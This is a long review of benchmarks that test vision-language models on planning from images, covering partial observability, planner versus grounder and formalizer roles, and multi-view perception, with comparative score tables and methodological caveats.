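In some benchmarks, each image is incomplete but the images together determine the state, as in BW-PO, the two-photograph Blocksworld test. The agent has to match and reconcile the images, but it doesn't choose where to look or need to remember anything. Nguyen and colleagues say that BW-PO does not test active perception.

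In other tasks the missing facts become visible when the agent moves. The usual example is household search, such as finding a mug. *Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Merlin, Parikh and colleagues) defines a simple form in which the robot fully observes objects within range of its sensors and does not observe those beyond it. The agent needs some idea of where things usually are, and it has to weigh the chance of finding something in a place against the effort of getting there. Deciding where to look may be harder than recognising the mug once it is in view.

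A hidden fact may also have been visible earlier. Suppose the robot saw the mug in C an hour ago and is now in the hall. It needs to have stored the mug's location, to retrieve it at the right moment, and to discard it if someone has since moved the mug. An agent that reacts only to its latest image will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out using the example of identical corridors.

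Such tests vary widely in how much they require an agent to remember. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually treat four consecutive frames of an Atari game as enough to determine its state. The software around the model can also keep track of earlier steps. In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (Bang, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a household agent receives one image per step and a record of earlier steps, including its position, the objects it saw and whether each action worked. The model doesn't have to create this record, but it still has to use it well.

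Finally, some facts stay hidden whatever the agent does. Some of ViPlan's household tasks include objects that look exactly alike, such as two copies of the same book, and the agent can't tell by looking which one the task refers to. Merler and colleagues put labelled boxes around the duplicates so that the agent can tell them apart. Without labels, the agent would have to choose an action that is acceptable either way, or report that it can't tell. If it had to pick one of two identical books, it could do no better than 50% on average.

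A single task often mixes these situations. Suppose the cupboard doors swing shut after each look. A robot that can't remember which ones it has opened, and picks at random, needs four openings on average instead of 1.85. It explores but doesn't remember, and the score alone doesn't show which ability is missing. Tao and colleagues separate the two abilities with three versions of the game Battleship. In the first, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and in the third, it also sees the ships. Better memory can close the gap between the first two versions. The third gives an upper limit that a player who can't see the ships often cannot reach.

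The wording of an instruction can also hide or reveal facts. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortened household instructions in ways that human annotators judged to leave the task unchanged. Compared with the full wording, the success rates of six agents fell by about 20% on average, and the agents returned empty plans about 54% more often. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents rely on inessential wording. But one of their changes cuts "from the fridge" out of "take the cup from the fridge", and if the cup is out of sight, those words had told the agent where to look. Another turns "put the cup back into the fridge" into "put the cup back", which the agent can do only if it remembers where the cup was. Part of the drop may therefore come from agents having to search or remember, which the full instructions had made unnecessary.

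These situations require different abilities, so success in one is weak evidence of success in another. A program that combines two photographs perfectly may be unable to decide where to point a camera, and a robot that searches well may still handle identical books badly. Tao and colleagues raise the same doubt about reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Researchers have tested most algorithms for hidden information only on simple forms of it, such as missing sensor readings or added noise.

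Even within one situation, a score may reflect something other than how well an agent copes with missing information. Tao and colleagues trained agents on simulated movement tasks with either the positions or the speeds removed. More often than not, an agent with a memory and incomplete readings beat a memoryless agent with complete ones. The type of neural network mattered more than the missing readings. They propose checking any such benchmark by giving otherwise similar agents more or less of the state and comparing their scores. If the extra information makes little difference, the score is weak evidence of how well an agent copes without it.

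## What is tested when images replace symbols?

When an agent gets a photograph of the three blocks instead of a list of facts, it has to find the blocks, tell them apart, and work out which rests on which before it can choose an action. The rules of Blocksworld stay the same, but a wrong plan can now come from misreading the picture or from planning badly, and the plan success rate does not distinguish the two.

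A model that reads the starting state correctly in 50% of problems and then plans correctly in 90% of those would solve 45% overall. So would a model that reads 90% correctly and then plans correctly in half of those. Perfect perception would raise the first model's score to 90%, but the second's only to 50%. Researchers try to separate perception from planning by giving the model part of the work and leaving the rest to ordinary programs.

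### Planner, formalizer and grounder

Take the side photograph of the three blocks again, in which blue sits on purple and purple has to go onto red.

A model in the planner role receives the photograph, the goal and the permitted actions, and outputs the actions itself. The correct answer is the four-step plan that begins with `unstack blue purple`. The answer doesn't show which facts the model took from the picture. If the plan starts with `pick-up purple`, the model may have failed to detect the blue block, or it may have detected the block but failed to apply the rule that the hand can't lift a covered block.

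A formalizer writes the PDDL problem file, the researchers supply the domain file, and a classical planner finds the plan. He et al. distinguish three levels of success: the file runs, the planner finds a plan, and the plan works from the true starting state. In the three-block example, a file can pass one level and fail the next. If the model leaves out `(clear blue)`, the planner treats that fact as false, so nothing can lift the blue block and no plan exists. If the model wrongly adds `(clear purple)`, the planner returns `pick-up purple` and `stack purple red`, which fail on the real table.

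He and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B on three sets of image problems. Every file the models wrote ran. The models left out true facts more often than they invented false ones, and the weaker Qwen model had the most trouble with the starting facts, which it had to read from the images. Both models did much better as formalizers than as planners. According to the researchers, one likely reason is that the models, unlike some text models, didn't reason at length before answering.

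A grounder only answers yes-no questions. A program turns each possible fact into a question, such as "Is the blue block on top of the purple block?" Three blocks give 16 questions: six about whether one block is on another, three each about whether a block is on the table, clear or held, and one about whether the hand is empty. The correct answer is yes for six of them. With n blocks there are (n + 1)² questions, so six blocks give 49.

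Fast Downward then plans from the answers. Before `unstack blue purple`, the program asks whether the hand is empty, whether blue is clear and whether blue is on purple. After the action, it asks whether the expected changes have happened. If an answer differs from what the plan requires, the program asks about every fact again and makes a new plan. (In a fourth role, the perceiver, the model only reports what a single view shows. That role is useful mainly when there are several views to combine.)

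### How ViPlan compares planners and grounders

Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare planners with grounders under the same conditions. It has two domains with 75 tasks each, 25 at each of three difficulty levels.

The Blocksworld pictures show three to six coloured blocks in labelled columns, with every block in view. They don't show a hand, so a single action moves a block from one column to the top of another. The three-block problem would take two moves in this version, blue to an empty column and then purple onto red. ViPlan's own problems take 3 to 15 moves.

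The household domain uses a simulated Fetch robot in iGibson. Its chores, which include sorting books, closing windows and packing food, take 4 to 15 actions. The robot has seven kinds of action, such as going to an object, grasping it and opening a container. The simulator provides facts about things out of view to the planner in words and to the grounder as symbols.

Both roles work in a closed loop, so they get a new image after each action and can change course. A planner may write out a complete plan, but the simulator runs only the first action before the planner plans again. If an action is impossible, the simulator leaves the state unchanged and reports the failure. DKPROMPT, an earlier comparison of the two roles, let the grounder replan but held the planner to its original plan.

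Merler and colleagues first screened 21 open models on a basic version of each role and kept the five with the best average. They then ran those five on four planner variants and four grounder variants. The planner variants differed in whether the model wrote a full plan or only the next action, and in whether it wrote out its reasoning. Some grounder variants added written reasoning, a note about earlier suspected mistakes, or both. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, in percent:

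| Role | Blocksworld, simple | medium | hard | all | Household, simple | medium | hard | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22 | 6 | 1 | **9** | 58 | 27 | 18 | **34** |
| Grounder | 67 | 47 | 24 | **46** | 11 | 1 | 3 | **5** |

Combining the two domains gives 22% for planners and 25% for grounders, which hides the difference entirely.

The gaps between the roles are much too large to be noise, but small differences between variants are not reliable. Each model attempted each task once per variant, and with 25 tasks per level the standard error on one model's score is up to 10 points. Choosing the five models on the same tasks may also have raised the scores a little. The averages also combine models with very different scores. As a basic grounder in Blocksworld, InternVL3.5 38B solved 83% of the tasks and Google's Gemma 3 27B solved 7%.

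### Why the order reverses

In Blocksworld, the stronger models answered almost every question about left, right and "on" correctly. They did worse on "clear", which the program phrased as whether a block was the topmost in its column. As long as the answers are right, Fast Downward orders the moves and never proposes an illegal one. Models that planned directly had to track the blocks themselves, and they often got stuck. One alternated between trying to move a green block to the column it was already in and trying to move a yellow block that had another on top of it.

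Small error rates matter because one episode can require up to 120 answers. If every mistake caused the episode to fail and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 98% of the time would succeed in about 9% of 120-question episodes (0.98^120), and one that was right 99% of the time would succeed in about 30%. On the hardest Blocksworld tasks, GPT-5.2 answered 98% of the questions correctly and solved 36% of the tasks. It did better than the calculation suggests because many episodes need fewer answers and some mistakes do no harm.

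In the household, the answers were far worse. GPT-5.2 was right 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the difficulty level. It solved 16% of the simple tasks and none of the others. Its accuracy varied widely by type of fact:

| Question about | GPT-5.2's accuracy across the three levels |
|---|---|
| whether the robot is holding an object | 86–98% |
| whether one object is next to another | 52–73% |
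| whether a container or window is open | 53–59% |
| whether an object is within reach | 42–63% |

Merler and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguity. A block is either on another or not, but whether an object is "next to" another or "within reach" depends on the cutoff one chooses.

The model can also get stuck repeating a wrong answer. In one case, it judged an open window to be closed, so the program told the robot to open it. The simulator rejected the action, so the image didn't change, and because the model was set to answer without randomness, it would tend to make the same mistake again. If the model instead denies a precondition that holds, the classical planner may be unable to find a plan that reaches the goal. Telling the model about its earlier answers barely helped.

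A planner doesn't need all these answers, because it only has to choose a sensible next action and can try another if the simulator rejects it. To put a book on a shelf, for example, it can work out "go to the book, grasp it, go to the shelf, place it" from the instruction and ordinary knowledge of books and shelves.

Merler and colleagues tested how much the planner relied on the image by giving one model, InternVL3.5 38B, a blank image and leaving the text unchanged. As a planner, the model solved 4% of tasks in Blocksworld, down from 16%, but still solved 24% (18 of 75) in the household. As a grounder, it fell to zero in both domains. The household planner could therefore get the same average from the text alone, which included the goal, the hidden facts and a record of earlier actions.

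That average combines two opposite changes. Without the picture, the model solved more of the simple household tasks (16 rather than 11) but fewer of the hard ones (none rather than 5). The simulator has random elements and each condition ran only once, so chance may explain part of these differences, but the picture may have helped in the longer tasks.

### Do other models show the same reversal?

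Merler and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 for reference, but did not use them to select the five models. Both show the same reversal as the open models. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) reran ViPlan's planner and grounder with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheaper Google model, and got the opposite order in both domains. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three levels. The rows from Merler and colleagues use the basic version of each role.

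| Model | Blocksworld planner | Blocksworld grounder | Household planner | Household grounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 7 | 47 | 39 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 75 | 59 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to write out its reasoning | 48 | 71 | 45 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 69 | 55 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, run by Azirar and colleagues | 77 | 33 | 3 | 31 |

GPT-5.2 did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1, but the GPT-5.2 runs used only the prompts that don't ask for written reasoning. The third row suggests that this matters. When GPT-4.1 had to write out its reasoning, its planner score in Blocksworld rose from 11% to 48%. So the prompts may explain part of the planners' weakness in Blocksworld.

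Written reasoning did not consistently help the five open models. On household tasks, the average for those that wrote full plans fell from 39% to 23% when they reasoned in writing. In one Blocksworld failure, a model repeated the same paragraph 24 times until it reached its 1,024-token limit. Only one model regularly ran out of tokens, and raising its limit to 4,096 brought the household average up to only 26%.

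Azirar and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower scores to its being a cheap model, but that can't explain why its Blocksworld planner beat the best published ViPlan planner at every level. The rerun covers only one model, but it shows that the kind of domain doesn't determine which role works better.

In Azirar and colleagues' own system, the model lists the facts, and a program then searches for a plan by trying actions in the simulator. With the same Gemini model, the system solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the Blocksworld tasks at the three levels, and 92%, 88% and 40% of the household tasks. These scores are the highest in their comparison, but a real robot can't try out actions and then undo them. They also describe the household's starting states in text, so the household scores may depend little on reading images.

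### Does hidden information explain the household scores?

Merler and colleagues write that partial observability hinders grounders in the household. Every block is visible in Blocksworld and much of the house is not, but the benchmark's design doesn't let us conclude that hidden information caused the drop from 46% in Blocksworld to 5% in the household.

The simulator supplies the hidden facts, and the program queries the model only about facts visible from where the robot stands, so the grounder's mistakes were about things in view. A limited viewpoint can still cause such mistakes, for instance if an open cupboard door looks closed from the robot's angle. But the grounder never has to remember facts it can no longer see or search for missing ones. Merler and colleagues say they supplied the hidden facts because the tasks would otherwise need a lot of exploration.

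The two domains also differ in many other ways, including their simulators and the kind of picture they use. Blocksworld has one action, while the household domain has seven. The household facts are vaguer, and the chores are familiar from everyday life. Household actions also sometimes fail, but this probably matters little. Merler and colleagues got similar results when they gave every Blocksworld move a 10% chance of failing in an early version of the benchmark.

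A cleaner test of the effect of hidden information would run the same chores in the same house twice, once with the robot's own camera and once with images that show every relevant fact. A third condition could give the models all the facts as text, to show how much of each failure comes from planning. ViPlan includes neither comparison. BW-PO, the two-photograph test by Nguyen and colleagues, comes closer to isolating this effect because it keeps the blocks and hides some of the facts.

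### Grounding with probabilities

An ordinary grounder has to answer yes or no even when the image doesn't show which is correct. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives two examples from ViPlan's household domain. In one, the robot has to put a book on a shelf, but the model mistakes a radio behind the gripper for the book and concludes that the robot is already holding it. The robot goes to the shelf and discovers the mistake only when it arrives. In the other, a bowl is inside a closed cabinet, but the model has no indication of this, so the robot keeps trying to go to a bowl it can't see.

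Their system keeps a belief state instead. For each fact, the model can answer true, false or "not enough evidence", and the program reads the model's probability for each answer. If "not enough evidence" is the most likely, the fact gets a probability of 0.5. Otherwise the program divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". It then multiplies the odds from this result by the odds from its earlier belief. For example, if the earlier probability that the robot held the book was 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a new image gives 80%, or 4 to 1, the new odds are 6 to 1, or about 86%. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

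The program then collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and searches for one plan that works in all of them. This is conformant planning, the method that would have the robot open all four cupboards to be sure of getting the mug. Azran and colleagues report that this method completes more tasks than yes-no grounding. However, multiplying the odds treats every image as independent evidence, so if the model mistakes the radio for the book from several angles, each repeated error raises the probability the program gives to the wrong answer.

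### Plan-Bench: scoring answers without carrying them out

*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses no simulator and tests 28 vision-language models on 699 questions about images. It is a different benchmark from PlanBench, the text-only test by Valmeekam and colleagues. Its three groups of questions cover spatial cognition, such as which object is in front and which is only a reflection in a mirror; temporal reasoning, such as putting events in order; and multi-step planning, such as finding a route or a sequence of moves that rearranges a scene.

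Random guessing would score 6.5%, because most of the questions are open-ended. The five commercial models did as follows, in percent:

| Model | Spatial cognition | Temporal reasoning | Multi-step planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4 | 78.1 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.4 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5 | 49.1 | 63.5 | 51.4 |
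| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8 | 57.1 | 43.9 | 46.4 |

The overall scores don't show how widely results vary between tasks. In the task closest to Blocksworld, the model sees a starting scene and a target scene and has to give the moves between them. Qwen3.8-Max solved 58% of these problems and Kimi K3 only 10%. Qwen3.8-Max scored 38% on counting objects across a series of images without counting any twice.

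Feng and colleagues compared ten models with their reasoning mode on and off. Extended reasoning helped much more than it did in ViPlan, adding 31 points on average in multi-step planning, 19 in temporal reasoning and 15 in spatial cognition. These models were newer and had a built-in reasoning mode, whereas ViPlan prompted mostly older models to reason under a tight token limit.

Without a simulator or a plan checker, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has to mark the answers. It compares each one with a reference and a list of acceptable alternatives. It agreed with human markers on all 200 answers they checked, so its error rate is probably below 2%. The model could still mark a valid plan wrong if the list doesn't cover it.

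*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) scores long plans using images mostly from real robots. Annotators record which steps must come before others. Starting from the first image, a model then goes through the proposed plan and judges whether each step is physically possible and whether the plan reaches milestones such as an open drawer. Half of the score is for matching the necessary steps and half is for completing the task. This method gives credit for any workable order, but it depends on the judge model correctly predicting what each action would do.

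Both benchmarks exclude movement errors from the score, but neither separates perception from planning within a question. A wrong answer to a rearrangement problem may come from a misread picture or an impossible move, just as in the planner role. The models also can't correct themselves. In ViPlan, an agent can try another action if the simulator refuses one, whereas in Plan-Bench a single wrong move can make the whole answer wrong.

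## What do several camera views test that one view does not?

ViPlan's Blocksworld images show every block in a labelled column, so one image contains the whole state. A single camera facing a real table rarely captures the whole state, because blocks hide one another and a flat image gives little information about depth. Many robots therefore carry several cameras, often one on the head and one on each gripper. The extra images help only if the agent can match objects across them, work out where each camera was, and decide what to believe when two images seem to contradict each other.

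This example adds two blocks to the scene in which red stands in front of purple and blue sits on purple. Orange stands on the table to the right of red, and green sits on orange. One camera photographs the scene from the front and another from the left, both level with the blocks.

| Photograph | What appears above what | Hidden block |
|---|---|---|
| front | blue above red, green above orange | purple, behind red |
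| left side | green above red, blue above purple | orange, behind red |

In the front photograph, the blue block could be resting on the red block or on something behind it. In the side photograph, taken from the left, the same is true of the green block. The two photographs together resolve both cases, because a block that rests on red must appear above red from every side. Blue appears above red only from the front and green only from the left, so nothing rests on red.

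The agent can easily match these blocks by colour, but it couldn't match three identical mugs that way. It also has to align the two viewpoints, since whatever stands to the right of red in the front photograph stands behind red in the side photograph. It needs this alignment to see that the apparent contradiction comes from the camera positions.

### Matching people and placing cameras

*Seeing from Another Perspective* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests matching and alignment without planning. Its benchmark, All-Angles Bench, has 2,132 multiple-choice questions about 90 real scenes, such as basketball games and kitchens, each filmed from at least three positions.

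On questions about how many people are in a scene, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 65.5% of the time when a single image showed everyone and 41.8% of the time when the people were spread over several images. In one example, it counted three people in one image and two in the other, and answered three, which was too low. Reporting the largest count gives the right answer whenever one camera sees everybody, so a test with only such scenes wouldn't reveal that the model hadn't matched people across images.

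Telling GPT-4o to describe each person, match the descriptions and then count raised its score on the spread-out scenes to 61.8%. Adding visual markers that link the images raised it to 67.3%. Markers also raised the score to 80% when one image showed everyone, so matching explains only part of the gain. InternVL2.5-38B, an open model with a higher starting score, gained 9 points from the markers on the spread-out scenes.

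For alignment, the models had to put four camera positions in clockwise order, choosing among three answers. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o scored 27% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34%, about the same as guessing. Humans scored 89% on a smaller sample. SpaceR, a model trained for spatial reasoning, reached 51%, but it did no better than the general models on most other types of question.

Yeh and colleagues also asked many questions in two versions, for example with the two views swapped. On questions about relative distance, GPT-4o got exactly one of the two versions right in about 70% of pairs. Two independent guesses with the same chance of success would give exactly one right answer at most half the time, so GPT-4o was probably favouring one kind of answer whatever the images showed.

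### Blocks photographed by a robot arm

Blocksworld-Real, by He and colleagues, makes several views part of a planning problem. It has 102 problems set up with real blocks. The robot arm's camera recorded a hundred frames as it swept around each arrangement, and the model receives four of them, evenly spaced in time. The plans average 12 steps.

Their other benchmark, ALFRED-Multi, has 150 tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores, for example moving a clock to a desk or microwaving some food. Each task comes with four to six images on average. The researchers kept only images that show at least one object the task requires, so the model never has to work out where to look.

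The paper compared six pipelines on these two benchmarks and on an older set of simulated Blocksworld images. In five of them, the model acted as a formalizer. The model had to identify the objects itself, and its only example of a PDDL file came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The table describes the pipelines and gives the share of true starting facts that two models included in their files.

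| Pipeline | What the model does | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct file | writes the PDDL problem file at once | 46% | 21% |
| Caption | describes the scene in words, then writes the file | 51% | 37% |
| Scene graph | lists the objects and the facts for each predicate, then writes the file | 49% | 25% |
| All facts together | names the objects, then marks every possible fact true or false in one answer | 41% | 21% |
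| One fact at a time | does the same with a separate call for each fact | 42% | 13% |
| Direct plan | writes the actions, with no file | – | – |

Direct planning solved almost none of the problems in any of the three sets with either model, and all five formalizer pipelines did better. The caption and scene-graph pipelines did better than writing the file directly. Captions generally brought 10% to 30% more successes but used many more tokens.

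The pipeline that queries the model about one fact at a time performed worst of the five. It resembles the grounder role, which did best in ViPlan's Blocksworld, but there each question concerned a single clear image. In Blocksworld-Real, the model has to find the relevant blocks in four overlapping photographs for each question. The models also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that several views make separate questions harder.

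The files mostly failed because they left out facts, as in the runs with GPT-5.2. Between 73% and 79% of the starting facts GPT-4.1 wrote down were true, but it wrote down only about half of the true ones. For a block standing alone on the table, the file must state both that the block is on the table and that nothing is on top of it. The models often gave only one of these facts, so the planner couldn't move the block.

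The form of the intermediate description affected which facts went missing. In one example, the caption described a stack of three blocks correctly but got a stack of two completely wrong. The scene graph for the same scene listed every block standing on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were on top of which.

He and colleagues concluded from their runs with newer models that the stronger ones have largely overcome the difficulty of reading relations from images.

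Blocksworld-Real differs from the simulated images in number of views, realism and image quality, so these results don't show how much difficulty the extra views add. A run with only one of the four frames would have helped isolate the effect of multiple views.

### Two photographs that contradict each other

BW-PO, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, tests conflict between views in isolation. It shows the starting state and the goal in a front and a side photograph each, so the agent has to reconstruct both states. Every method also receives a list of the blocks.

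The benchmark has six sets of 110 problems. Five of them have 6, 12, 20, 40 and 100 blocks per scene, respectively. The blocks come in six colours, and in the larger sets each block carries a number so the model can name it. The sixth has six blocks per scene and tests depth ambiguity.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three roles. The planner sees all four photographs at once, while the formalizer and the perceiver see one state at a time. The perceiver only lists the columns of blocks in each photograph, from bottom to top, and doesn't have to decide which photograph is misleading.

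### How the perceiver method settles a conflict

For the five-block scene, a model that correctly reads both photographs reports "red, blue" and "orange, green" from the front, and "red, green" and "purple, blue" from the side.

A program splits each column into claims. The column "red, blue" gives the claim that blue is on red and two claims about empty places, one below red and one above blue. The program then adds up the support for each claim across the views. Each supporting view adds 2 to a claim that one block is on another and 1 to a claim that a place is empty, so a contact detected in one view outweighs a conflicting claim from another view that the place is empty.

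An optimization program called Z3 assigns every block a column and a height. Its only strict rule is that two blocks can't occupy the same place. Among the arrangements that obey this rule, it picks the one where the true claims have the highest total weight.

In the five-block scene, there are four claims about contact, each with weight 2. The claims about empty places add up to 8, and all of them hold in each of the three arrangements that compete for the highest total:

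| Arrangement | Contact claims that hold | Total weight | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue on purple, green on orange | blue on purple, green on orange | 4 + 8 = 12 | 22 + 8 = 30 |
| blue on red, green on orange | blue on red, green on orange | 4 + 8 = 12 | 13 + 8 = 21 |
| blue on purple, green on red | blue on purple, green on red | 4 + 8 = 12 | 13 + 8 = 21 |

The basic weights leave a three-way tie. To break it, the program adds a bonus for reliable blocks. A block is reliable if the reports name at most one block directly above it and at most one directly below it. Red isn't reliable, because the reports put both blue and green on it. Blue and green aren't either, since each has two possible supports. Purple and orange are. The bonus is

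B = 1 + (the sum of the weights of all contact claims) = 1 + 8 = 9,

and a contact claim receives it once for each reliable block it mentions. "Blue on purple" and "green on orange" rise from 2 to 11, while the two claims about red stay at 2. The correct arrangement wins by 30 to 21.

In the original three-block scene, the result depends instead on the claims about empty places. Red and purple are both reliable there, so "blue on red" and "blue on purple" both get the bonus. The side photograph shows nothing on top of red, and that one claim puts "blue on purple" ahead, 13 to 12.

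Another program turns the winning arrangement into PDDL facts, and Fast Downward finds the plan.

The method relies on a regularity in the depth set, where every claim that the other view doesn't contradict is correct, and one view is right whenever the two disagree. It doesn't use camera positions or align the views. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this regularity follows from how they built the scenes. In a cluttered kitchen, both cameras could be wrong about what a cup stands on. The team expects the approach to carry over to other tasks with discrete facts, but it would need a richer set of rules, and they haven't measured what that would require.

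### Results on BW-PO

The table gives the plan success rate, in percent, for the open model Gemma-4-31B and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from Google.

| Problem set | Gemma planner | Gemma formalizer | Gemma perceiver | Gemini planner | Gemini formalizer | Gemini perceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 97 | 73 | 71 | 100 |
| 6 blocks | 82 | 62 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 blocks | 56 | 20 | 86 | 81 | 95 | 100 |
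| 20 blocks | 2 | 2 | 22 | 29 | 93 | 100 |
| 40 blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 89 | 90 |
| 100 blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 84 |

The ordinary six-block set is saturated, since a third model, Qwen3.5-122B, solved all 110 problems in every role. On the depth set, which has the same number of blocks, Qwen solved no problems as planner or formalizer but 95% as perceiver. The models failed when the two views appeared to show different states, not merely because they had two partial views.

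To find the cause of the failures, Nguyen and colleagues checked the support of all 1,320 block placements in the depth set. The two views agreed on 389, only one view showed the block in 519, and the views disagreed on 412. In each disagreement, one of the two views was correct. As planner or formalizer, Gemma and Qwen chose the correct one 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Gemini did so 91% to 93% of the time, but its errors still spoiled many plans, because a plan needs every block right in both states. With the perceiver method, all three models chose correctly at least 99.8% of the time.

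The planner figures in this analysis are upper bounds. A planner never writes down the state, so the researchers inferred its beliefs from its actions. They couldn't do this for blocks the plan didn't touch, so for the open models they could score less than 40% of placements.

Even when Nguyen and colleagues told the two open models the rules of the scene (all blocks are the same size, and each rests on exactly one other block or on the table), neither got above 3% as planner or formalizer. Without the reliability bonus, the perceiver method still solved 79% to 83% of the depth problems, so most of the gain comes from having a program count the claims and search for a consistent arrangement.

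The method depends on accurate reports. With the smaller model Gemma-4-12B, the perceiver solved only 13% of the depth problems and 28% of the ordinary six-block problems.

Leaving blocks out is also a problem. At 100 blocks, when Gemma-4-31B was the perceiver, 92% of the placements it reported were correct, but it reported fewer than 10% of the true placements. Qwen reported 5% of them. Gemini reported 98.9%, which was enough to solve 84% of the problems.

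The open models may have done poorly partly because their answers were too long. The limit on reasoning was 32,768 tokens per call, and a perceiver makes two calls per problem. At 100 blocks, Gemma and Qwen averaged about 58,000 tokens per problem, close to the combined limit, so many answers were probably cut off. A higher limit might not be enough, though, since Gemma used only about 12,000 tokens on the same problems with reasoning switched off and still solved none. The images were also only 256 pixels wide, which leaves little room for a hundred numbered blocks.

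Reasoning had no consistent effect on the smaller scenes either. On the depth set, Gemma as perceiver scored 100% without reasoning and 97% with it, and used about a twentieth of the tokens when reasoning was off. On 12 blocks, turning reasoning off cut the score from 86% to 38%.

### Eleven scenes, 110 problems

For each set with 12 or more blocks, Nguyen and colleagues photographed 11 arrangements and made a problem from every ordered pair, giving 110 problems. The six-block sets use some additional arrangements because the researchers dropped pairs solvable in fewer than five actions. They warn that the problems are not statistically independent.

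Each arrangement is the start of 10 problems and the goal of 10 others, so a model that always misreads one arrangement will fail about 20 of the 110 problems and score 82%. If it misreads three, it can solve only the 8 × 7 = 56 problems that use the other eight, or 51%, which happens to be Qwen's score as perceiver on 12 blocks. A gap of 18 points between two methods may therefore come from one pair of photographs. The differences on the depth set, from near zero to above 95%, are far too large to explain this way. But Gemini's scores on 12 blocks, 81% as planner and 95% as formalizer, don't reliably show which role is better.

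### Why did direct planning fail in one study and work in the other?

He and colleagues found direct planning close to useless on photographs of real blocks. On BW-PO's ordinary six-block set, it solved between 82% and 100% of the problems. Both benchmarks use real blocks and several views, and both count only valid plans, so it is tempting to conclude that the models improved. They probably did, but much else changed:

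| | Blocksworld-Real | BW-PO, six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-122B, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Output limit | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens for reasoning |
| Images | four frames from a moving camera, some blurred or with poor colour | one front and one side photograph of each state |
| Goal | in words | in photographs |
| List of blocks | the model has to make it | supplied |

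The output limit may matter most. A model that plans directly has to read the images and keep track of 12 moves, and 1,024 tokens leave little room to write out that work. The models in PlanBench improved sharply once they could reason at length, and He and colleagues suggest that their models lacked this kind of reasoning. In their later runs, GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, also did far worse as a planner than as a formalizer, so using a newer model doesn't seem to be enough to fix this weakness.

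The list of blocks is another candidate. When GPT-4.1 wrote the file directly, it named only 69% of the relevant objects. A plan can't succeed if it needs a block the model missed, and BW-PO prevents that mistake by giving the model a list of the blocks.

Formalizers don't consistently beat planners either. On BW-PO's 6 and 12 blocks, Gemma did better as a planner. On 20 and 40 blocks, where the plans are long, Gemini could still read nearly every block and did much better as a formalizer. Handing the search to a classical planner seems to help when the plan is hard and the model reads the blocks accurately. Separating these explanations would require running one model on one set of photographs under both output limits, with and without the list of blocks, which neither study did.

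### Robots with cameras on the head and hands

Blocks have clear edges, and each one rests on one thing. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests matching and alignment on messier pictures. Its benchmark, MV-RoboBench, has 1,708 five-option questions based on recordings of real robots handling objects. Some of the robots have a camera on the head and one on each of two grippers, and others have four cameras around the workspace. People wrote and checked the questions. No robot moves during the test.

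Four of the eight tasks concern the layout of the scene, and four concern what the robot should do. The scores are in percent:

| Task | What the model has to choose | Random | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-view matching | the box around the same object in another view | 18 | 26 | 40 | 29 | 95 |
| Distance judgement | the object nearest to or farthest from the gripper | 19 | 43 | 56 | 55 | 94 |
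| Viewpoint identification | the gripper image from the same moment as a head image | 20 | 32 | 38 | 44 | 92 |
| 3D consistency | the objects' coordinates on a 5 × 5 × 5 grid | 19 | 6 | 49 | 82 | 94 |
| Action planning | a sequence of movement directions that completes the task | 19 | 30 | 65 | 79 | 86 |
| Step execution | a short movement, such as one that picks something up | 22 | 32 | 51 | 68 | 90 |
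| Trajectory selection | the drawn path that would work | 21 | 42 | 66 | 55 | 88 |
| Affordance recognition | the best place to grasp | 20 | 28 | 32 | 39 | 89 |
| All tasks | | 20 | 31 | 50 | 56 | 91 |

The human score is the average for five people with a computer science background and no time limit. These are the best models of 2025, and later ones may do better.

GPT-5 did worst at matching, the task that most directly requires two images. It did far better at giving coordinates, perhaps because one reference image highlights all the objects to place, and a model can estimate much of the layout from it. In the viewpoint task, the wrong options include the other gripper's image from the same moment and the correct gripper's images from other moments, so the model has to work out what the gripper would see from its position, not just recognize the right objects.

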